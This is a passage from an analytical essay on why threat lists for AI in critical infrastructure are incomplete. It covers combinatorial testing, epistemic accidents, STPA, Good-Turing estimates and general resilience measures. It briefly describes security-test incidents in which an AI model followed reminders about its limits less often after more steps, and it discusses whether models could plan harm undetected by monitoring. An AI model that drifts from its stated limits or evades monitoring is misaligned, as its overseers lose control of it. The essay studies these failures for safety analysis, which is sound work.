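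Kuhn's limit of six is less certain than it looks in the table, because the figures come only from failures that someone diagnosed. If each condition holds independently one time in ten, a combination of eight occurs once in 100 million uses, so it rarely gets into the records. It would still occur about every 100 days in a service that people use a million times a day.

AI components raise a further difficulty because a language model's input can be any text, rather than settings for a few switches, and an agent's input includes whatever it finds while working. Testers can sort inputs by features such as length, language or whether two instructions conflict. But they have to think of the features, so their list can have the same gaps as a list of threats.

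Anthropic's security-test incidents involved about six main conditions, in line with Kuhn's figures. A tester could have made switches for most of them, such as whether the internet connection was live and whether the practice target was in reach. But in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and few testers would have thought to make a switch for that. Mythos 5 obeyed a reminder about its limits much less often once it had taken three more steps, so a tester would also have to include the number of steps since an instruction as a condition.

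Randomness is a smaller obstacle. An agent may respond differently to the same situation, so each test must be run more than once. A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in one run out of ten. Repeating all 279 tests 29 times would take about 8,100 runs, far fewer than Anthropic had to review after the incidents. Combinatorial testing is therefore practical for AI developers, but its results would cover only the conditions they had named.

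### Tests that rest on false beliefs

The sociologist John Downer also thinks that analysts will always miss some accidents, but for a different reason. His article *737-Cabriolet* (2011) is about an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof at 24,000 feet on 28 April 1988. The pilots landed the aircraft, but the rush of air had swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death.

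Boeing's engineers had foreseen cracks in the fuselage. They believed that a crack would stop at the reinforcing straps in the skin and open a small flap, which would let the pressure out safely. Tests supported this, but they used cracks surrounded by sound metal. On the Aloha aircraft, the glue between overlapping sheets had failed with age, and many small cracks had formed along a row of rivets. These cracks joined and ran past the straps.

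Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a belief engineers had good reason to hold turns out to be false. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, it does not require a complicated system or an unlikely coincidence. Cracks were on the list, along with a safeguard and a successful test. Testing more combinations would not have helped if every test had used sound metal.

An accident fits Downer's idea only if the belief behind it was reasonable. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. They blame business pressure for this, so the fatal accidents that followed are poor examples of Downer's idea.

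Anthropic's *Risk Report* depends on a belief of the kind Downer had in mind. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning harm without being detected by the monitoring systems. The LessWrong commentary calls this the central claim, because several others depend on taking the lack of evidence of serious misalignment as a sign that there is none. If the first claim is false, those claims fail together, like pumps that share a power supply. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

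Downer's argument shows that a list can be wrong, but not that a particular interaction must be missing from it. It also applies to every method of analysis, so it is no reason to prefer one over another. His conclusion is less pessimistic than Perrow's in one respect, because engineers who discover a false belief about a design can protect every aircraft of that design. After the Aloha accident, regulators and airlines changed how they inspected ageing aircraft.

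Such lessons last longest when designs change slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, and what was true of one model may be false of the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives a similar reason, "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", for doubting that developers can soon match the safety arguments of aviation or nuclear power.

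### Listing losses instead of paths

All three arguments are about lists of the ways an accident could develop. Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that engineers can still prevent whole classes of accident by analysing hazards. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that people want to avoid and looks for commands that could lead to them. Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes the method in four steps. The example here is a program that automatically moves traffic off failing servers, like the one that spread Microsoft's email failure in November 2026.

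1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss is that customers cannot use the service. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, and here it is that working servers receive more traffic than they can handle.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The program tells the network where to send traffic, and health checks tell the program which servers are responding. Engineers can pause the program. A maintenance schedule and other services' failover programs also affect the load on the same servers.
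3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA allows four ways, which the table applies to the command "move traffic off this server".
4. Ask what could cause each unsafe command, or stop a safe one from taking effect.

| How the command can be unsafe | In the example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Customers keep reaching a dead server |
| Given when it does harm | The other servers have no room, or the traffic itself causes the fault |
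| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Traffic arrives before the receiving servers are ready |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Traffic keeps moving after the receiving servers begin to fail |

The second row produces the most interesting answers in the last step. The program might move traffic wrongly because it treats a silent server as broken. The health checks cannot correct this, because a server frozen by its own traffic is just as silent. The program may also have no record that maintenance has removed some of the other servers.

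The analyst can then write a rule that the program must stop and call an engineer if servers begin to fail soon after they receive moved traffic. The analyst does not need to know about Microsoft's July fix or about locks, because the rule applies to any fault that travels with the traffic. STPA therefore avoids much of the problem with the definition, since a list can contain the hazard even when nobody has anticipated how it would come about.

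It also avoids some of the counting problem. Ten programs with five commands each give 50 commands and 200 questions, and an eleventh program adds only 20 more. But the analyst still has to consider combinations in the second row, which requires thinking of the circumstances in which a normally helpful command does harm. STPA includes questions about wrong beliefs, missing feedback and conflicting commands, but these do not guarantee that the analyst will think of every case. That row is also much easier to fill in after November 2026 than it would have been before.

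### What STPA finds and misses

The *STPA Handbook* reports that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those who used STPA found its cause. Such a test is the best available answer to the problem of hindsight. But Leveson developed STPA, so her account of the comparisons is not neutral.

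Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) found a smaller difference. They applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, an older method for examining how each part could fail, to the same collision-avoidance system for cars, and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. A single car system may have too few interacting controllers for STPA's advantage to appear. Users also cannot tell from either method how many hazards both have missed.

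STPA also depends on an accurate diagram. The diagram will omit any controller or connection that nobody knows about, and it will reflect the analyst's false beliefs, so Downer's argument still applies. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so a company with 200 unsafe commands to prevent has to decide by other means which to deal with first.

There is less evidence on AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied the method to another group's published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside a company. He found causes of harm that he thought a less structured analysis might miss. The method can therefore be used on AI, but the system was hypothetical, so there was no accident record to compare with his results.

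Kroll and colleagues describe a case that suits STPA's questions about beliefs. American health organizations used a model to decide which patients should get extra care, with the past cost of patients' care as the measure of how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model worked as designed. An analyst following the fourth step would ask how the system determines who is ill, and might have noticed that it measured only spending. But the developers had been worried about bias and still missed this, so asking the right question does not guarantee that an analyst will find the problem.

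AI agents are harder to analyse because an agent that can write and run its own programs has no fixed set of commands. The analyst has to group its actions by effect, such as "acts on a computer outside the test", or analyse the commands given by the people in charge of it. In Anthropic's exercises, for example, the testers' command "start the run" was unsafe whenever the practice machine had a live internet connection, and the testers got no feedback about whether it had one. An analyst could have found that missing feedback without guessing what the model would do with the connection.

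### Estimating what a list leaves out

Analysts who have a record of past incidents can estimate how often the next one will be something new. The British statistician I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If a record has *N* incidents and *n*₁ of them are the only one of their kind, the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is about:

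*n*₁/*N*

If 40 of 200 recorded incidents are each the only one of their kind, the estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is 40/200, or a fifth, so about two of the next ten should be new. The estimate is the share of recorded incidents that would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 199, which is true of exactly those 40. It is uncertain because the record is small. If another 20 kinds had each occurred twice, a standard approximation would put the true figure between about 12% and 28%.

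The Good-Turing rule assumes that incidents occur independently and that the mixture of kinds stays the same. Neither is quite true of AI. One flaw in a widely used model can cause many incidents in a week, which makes the record look more repetitive than it would if incidents were independent. Developers also keep giving models new abilities and permissions. A record full of chatbot errors is a poor guide to agents that can change live systems, and an estimate based on it would probably be too low.

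The rule also depends on people agreeing about what makes two incidents the same kind. Analysts will conclude that every future incident will be new if they describe each one in full detail, because no two will be alike, and that none will be new if they sort everything into four broad categories. Classifying Three Mile Island raised the same problem. Analysts looking for interaction failures could sort incidents by which parts affected one another and how, and should settle the categories before they count.

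Even a sound estimate gives only the number of incidents, not the harm they do. The fifth of incidents that are new could all be trivial, or they could include the worst accident on record. An incident can also be new to the record but already in a threat model. For example, threat lists already include a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make, though no such attack has happened.

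Two teams working separately can make a similar estimate for a list that people wrote by thinking ahead. Suppose one team finds 30 ways for a system to fail, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of what the first team found, so its 40 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would then be 60. Together the teams found 50, which leaves about ten that neither found. Anthropic could test its claim about the eight pathways this way by asking outsiders to write their own list before they see the company's.

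This estimate is usually too low, because people with similar training overlook the same things, and the failures that are hardest to imagine are likely to be missing from both lists. Using two AI models as the teams would work poorly for the same reason, since their errors often match.

Data for the Good-Turing rule may soon be easier to get. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the summary included the number of incidents that were each the only one of their kind, anyone could do the calculation. But the California law defines those incidents largely by the same closed list of acts, so the data would not include a blackout caused by two well-behaved models.

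## Defences that do not depend on foreseeing the path

An operator who knows that a threat list is incomplete must still decide how to guard against the threats it omits. Lifeboats, the example Dulac and colleagues gave, are just as useful whether the hull has struck a rock or sprung a leak. Other measures that don't depend on the cause of a failure limit how far it spreads, slow it down, or keep an essential service running afterwards.

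General measures can also create hazards. In 1915 the passenger ship *Eastland*, which was already top-heavy, took on extra lifeboats and rafts. A few weeks later it rolled over at its mooring in Chicago, and 844 people died. Most of the evidence on whether general measures help or do harm comes from single cases like this.

### Simpler designs and separate cells

Dulac and colleagues rank backups and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer simpler designs. Removing a part also removes every interaction it could have had. Taking ten parts out of a system of 100 eliminates 19% of the possible pairs and 35% of the possible groups of four.

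Removing those ten parts means losing whatever they did. Simplifying can also backfire if it makes one part serve several purposes. A single network for radar and radio was presumably simpler for the FAA to run than two, but it let one installation disrupt both. The case for simpler designs rests mainly on this kind of reasoning, with a few examples such as the jet engine.

Separation keeps the parts but puts barriers between groups of them. Air traffic control does this with sectors and phases of flight, and limits what passes between them to a controlled handover. AWS's division into regions kept most of the October 2025 outage in northern Virginia, although some Redshift customers could not log in anywhere. Microsoft's partitions failed when it needed them. A barrier works only if nothing crosses it, and a forgotten crossing is the kind of hidden link Perrow described.

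Separate cells also need more spare capacity. Suppose demand in ten cells varies independently with the same standard deviation, and each cell keeps a reserve of twice that amount. If the cells shared one reserve, their ups and downs would partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of total demand would be only √10, or about 3.2, times that of one cell. Ten separate reserves therefore add up to about 3.2 times the capacity of a shared reserve that gives the same protection.

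Governments now want infrastructure operators to prepare to disconnect their systems on a large scale. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), published in July with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others, explains how to cut vital control systems off from all other networks. The wider programme tells operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet and their suppliers may be unreliable, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), a CISA official described it as advice on what to do when cybersecurity fails.

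Isolating a system is harder than unplugging a cable because the system may depend on the network it is being cut off from. A pump controller might, for instance, get its clock time from an office server. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water utilities to map every connection and remove any dependency that would break isolation. It also advises keeping a paper copy of the isolation plan, since staff may be unable to reach a copy stored on the network when they need it.

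### Spare capacity and rate limits

Spare capacity absorbs a surge whatever its cause. If jobs arrive at random at a single machine and take varying times to process, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time a job spends there as:

*T*/(1 − ρ)

When a machine is using 95% of its capacity, a job takes on average 20 times as long as it would on an idle machine, and at 90% it takes ten times as long. Cutting use from 60% to 55% only reduces the multiple from 2.5 to 2.2, so the first small amount of slack helps far more than later additions. The best evidence that slack helps is that Microsoft Teams kept working for most of the November 2026 outage because it had another gateway to move to. But managers may treat idle capacity as waste and use it for growth, and then the slack disappears without anyone deciding to take more risk.

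A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time. Suppose a program can open one circuit breaker a minute and staff need 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop the program. It can then wrongly disconnect at most 15 circuits, whether the cause is a bug, a bad sensor or an attacker who controls the program. With no limit, it could disconnect every circuit it controls at once. The limit also slows the response to an emergency, because the same program would need an hour to reconnect 60 circuits.

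AWS engineers helped end the lease collapse by limiting incoming work, which is good evidence that limits can stop an overload. But a badly chosen limit can make matters worse, as in the Flash Crash, when the selling program's own trades raised its limit. A limit is safer when it is a fixed number that the system cannot influence.

### Staged rollout and deliberate faults

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without trying it on a small group first. About 8.5 million machines crashed, and the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. It promised to release such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up in the first group before most customers received the update.

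Staged rollout works well for faults that appear quickly. Suppose a fault crashes one machine in 1,000 each day. A one-day trial on 100 machines has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a trial on 10,000 would produce about ten crashes. Staged rollout cannot reveal a fault that needs unusual conditions, as Microsoft found with its July fix. It also delays security patches and leaves old and new versions running side by side. L3Harris blamed the November ground stop on an incompatibility between two types of router, a risk that grows while a network mixes old and new equipment.

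Operators of AI can use the same method if their supplier lets them keep the old version of a model while they try the new one. If the supplier changes a hosted model for every customer at once, no customer can serve as an early warning for the others.

Deliberate fault injection, or "chaos engineering", means causing failures on purpose to test how a system responds. Netflix popularised it with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. Netflix later rehearsed the loss of a whole AWS region. When a DynamoDB fault disrupted AWS's northern Virginia region in September 2015, the company reported only brief trouble and credited its drills. This is Netflix's own account of one event, and a company that runs such drills is probably more careful in other ways, which could also help explain the result.

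A drill can find an interaction that nobody has imagined, because engineers only have to choose the fault, not predict its consequences. If AWS had cut a test region off from DynamoDB for three hours, it would probably have discovered the lease collapse. But a drill on a live system can cause a real accident, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor exploded during a safety test.

### Manual fallback and different suppliers

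In December 2015 attackers took control of the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. This is strong evidence for manual fallback because the crews did not need to understand the attack first. The recovery depended on equipment that people could still work by hand and on staff who knew how.

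Keeping those skills takes staff time in ordinary years, so organizations are tempted to write a plan and do nothing more. One heading in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) reads "Response capacity exists on paper only". The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" and gave the example of plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear meltdown, for which nobody had any relevant experience. Switching to manual control also adds risk, because it usually happens during an emergency.

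Using several suppliers protects against a flaw in one supplier's product but makes small failures more frequent. Suppose half the utilities in a region use one forecasting model and half use another, and each model fails independently on one day in 100. At least one model will fail on about two days in 100, twice as often as if all the utilities used the same model. Both will fail together on only one day in 10,000, whereas a single shared model would disrupt every utility on one day in 100. Staff must also learn and maintain two systems. The benefit for AI would probably be smaller in practice, because language models often share errors.

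### Reports of near misses

Shared reports let one organization learn from another's partial failures. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty. Flying has since become much safer, but so much else changed that nobody can say how much the reports contributed. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose similar reporting for AI, because many risks depend on context and may appear only after release.

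Reporting costs little compared with spare capacity, but it is hard to do well. The Future Society's report lists as obstacles inconsistent definitions of an AI incident, late detection, and the difficulty of giving companies a reason to disclose. Even mandatory records can have gaps. Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that petrochemical companies gave some of their riskiest work to contractors, whose deaths then did not appear in the industry's safety statistics.

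A report can also lead to the wrong remedy. Perrow describes Scott Snook's study of how American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying UN peacekeeping officials. The military then took hundreds of corrective steps, most of them largely irrelevant. The flights had gone wrong once in more than 1,000 sorties, through a combination of small mistakes and mismatched organizations. Blocking each step of the last accident may do little to prevent the next one, so reports are most useful when they lead to more slack or fewer links.

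### Perrow's own advice

Perrow thought some systems should not exist. In *Normal Accidents* he judged each technology by its potential for catastrophe and the cost of doing without it. He wanted societies to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and aircraft. In 2001 he argued more generally that societies should abandon systems that could kill hundreds at once, scale them back sharply, or completely redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled. By then he accepted that engineers might eventually find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

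His example of a safer design is Canada's CANDU reactors, which were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. American utilities had adopted a design from the nuclear navy, whose reactors were smaller and safer, and enlarged it to save money. Dulac and colleagues are more hopeful about redesign, but they add that someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable, and that engineers can only inform this decision.

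### What is possible for AI in infrastructure

Abandoning a use of AI is easy while the older method still works. A utility that decides against giving a model control of its breakers loses only the expected improvement. Once it has handed over control and retired the old software and the staff who knew it, going back could be very costly. The Carnegie study by Pendleton and colleagues draws on established practice in adopting new technology to offer remedies to federal and state governments, businesses and other bodies. Its central argument is that they should act now, before reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive.

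They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to cyberattacks that they still struggle to handle. CI Fortify supports the comparison, because it asks operators to prepare to undo those connections some thirty years later. A plant that cuts itself off from outside networks also loses access to any AI model that runs in a distant data centre, so it must either host the model itself or be able to operate without it.

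Maas proposes restricting and redesigning AI, though he calls his proposals largely speculative. He would reduce the coupling or opacity of AI systems and limit their autonomy or speed outside the settings they were built for. He also favours varied designs and shared incident reports. He warns against relying on a human supervisor alone, because that person may serve mainly as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails. He writes that AI is arguably easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant, but that nobody can design out the risk completely without losing many of AI's benefits.

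Restriction is the most practical of Perrow's options for AI, because an operator can change a model's permissions without rebuilding the plant. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest four modes of oversight for different sectors. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued jointly by nine agencies from seven countries, covers both whether AI is needed and what fail-safes it should have, according to Utility Dive. Whether a plant needs AI at all is a smaller version of Perrow's first question.

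### The case against general measures

Slack costs money every day, while the accident it prevents may never happen. The organization that pays for it also gets only part of the benefit. Perrow describes a reinsurance company that earned more from currency trading than from careful underwriting. It enlarged its trading staff and cut its property inspectors, and the trading profits more than covered its extra losses from fires and explosions. The public bore the rest of the harm. A utility that cuts its reserves is in a similar position, since its customers bear much of the harm from a blackout.

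General measures can also be too vague to enforce. An inspector can check whether a bank installed a particular patch, but not whether the bank is "resilient". CI Fortify is not binding, although Crowell & Moring expects it to influence lawsuits and insurance disputes after an incident (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). Binding rules have limits too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that organizations can comply fully with their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe.

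Better drafting can make such rules less vague, and the electricity industry has solved part of this problem. Grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires the network to keep working after it loses any single major line or generator. The rule applies whatever the cause of the loss, and engineers can check compliance by calculation. But operators still need to know the state of the network. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms at an Ohio utility, staff did not realize they were losing lines, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. A regulator could write a similar rule for AI by requiring a plant to meet its service targets for three days with every AI model switched off.

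The strongest objection is that known threats still need specific defences. Isolation does little against an attacker already inside the network, a possibility CI Fortify tells operators to consider. Unlike a storm, an attacker can also search for whatever the slack does not cover. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", because many entries were added only after an accident showed they were needed. Ignoring such knowledge would be reckless. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, recommends both stronger cyber defences and greater resilience.

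### Dividing a budget

Suppose a utility has $8 million a year to spend. A listed threat, such as a known kind of cyberattack, costs it $8 million in an average year, and accidents missing from its list cost *U* million. Each $1 million of specific defence halves the loss from the listed threat and does nothing else. Each $4 million of general slack halves every loss. If the utility spends *s* million on the specific defence and *g* million on slack, the expected yearly loss in millions is:

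(8 × (1/2)^*s* + *U*) × (1/2)^(*g*/4)

The table gives the loss for three values of *U*.

| Specific defence / slack | *U* = 0.75 | *U* = 3 | *U* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million / none | 0.78 | 3.03 | 12.03 |
| $5 million / $3 million | 0.59 | 1.93 | 7.28 |
| $3 million / $5 million | 0.74 | 1.68 | 5.47 |
| $1 million / $7 million | 1.41 | 2.08 | 4.76 |
| None / $8 million | 2.19 | 2.75 | 5.00 |

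The specific defence reduces loss four times as fast as slack, but only loss from the listed threat. It is therefore the better purchase until that threat makes up only a quarter of the loss that slack addresses. A utility that treats its list as complete sets *U*, the loss from unlisted threats, to zero, so it never reaches that point and buys no slack.

Nobody can measure *U* well, but the best split changes proportionally less than *U* does. When *U* rises sixteenfold, from 0.75 to 12, the best spending on the listed threat falls from $5 million to $1 million. A utility that does not know which value is right could spend $3 million on the listed threat and $5 million on slack, and its loss would be at most a quarter above the lowest possible in all three cases.

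The best split also depends on how well slack works. If halving losses took $16 million of slack instead of $4 million, the best split at *U* = 3 would be about $5.3 million for the specific defence and $2.7 million for slack. Some unlisted accidents may also get past the slack entirely, as when a fault follows the traffic to a spare server. If such accidents caused half the unlisted loss, the best split would be $4 million each, and the expected loss would be $2.5 million instead of $1.68 million. To help estimate how much its slack achieves, an operator can run drills in which somebody switches off a part on purpose and times how long the service lasts, but these drills cannot measure *U*.
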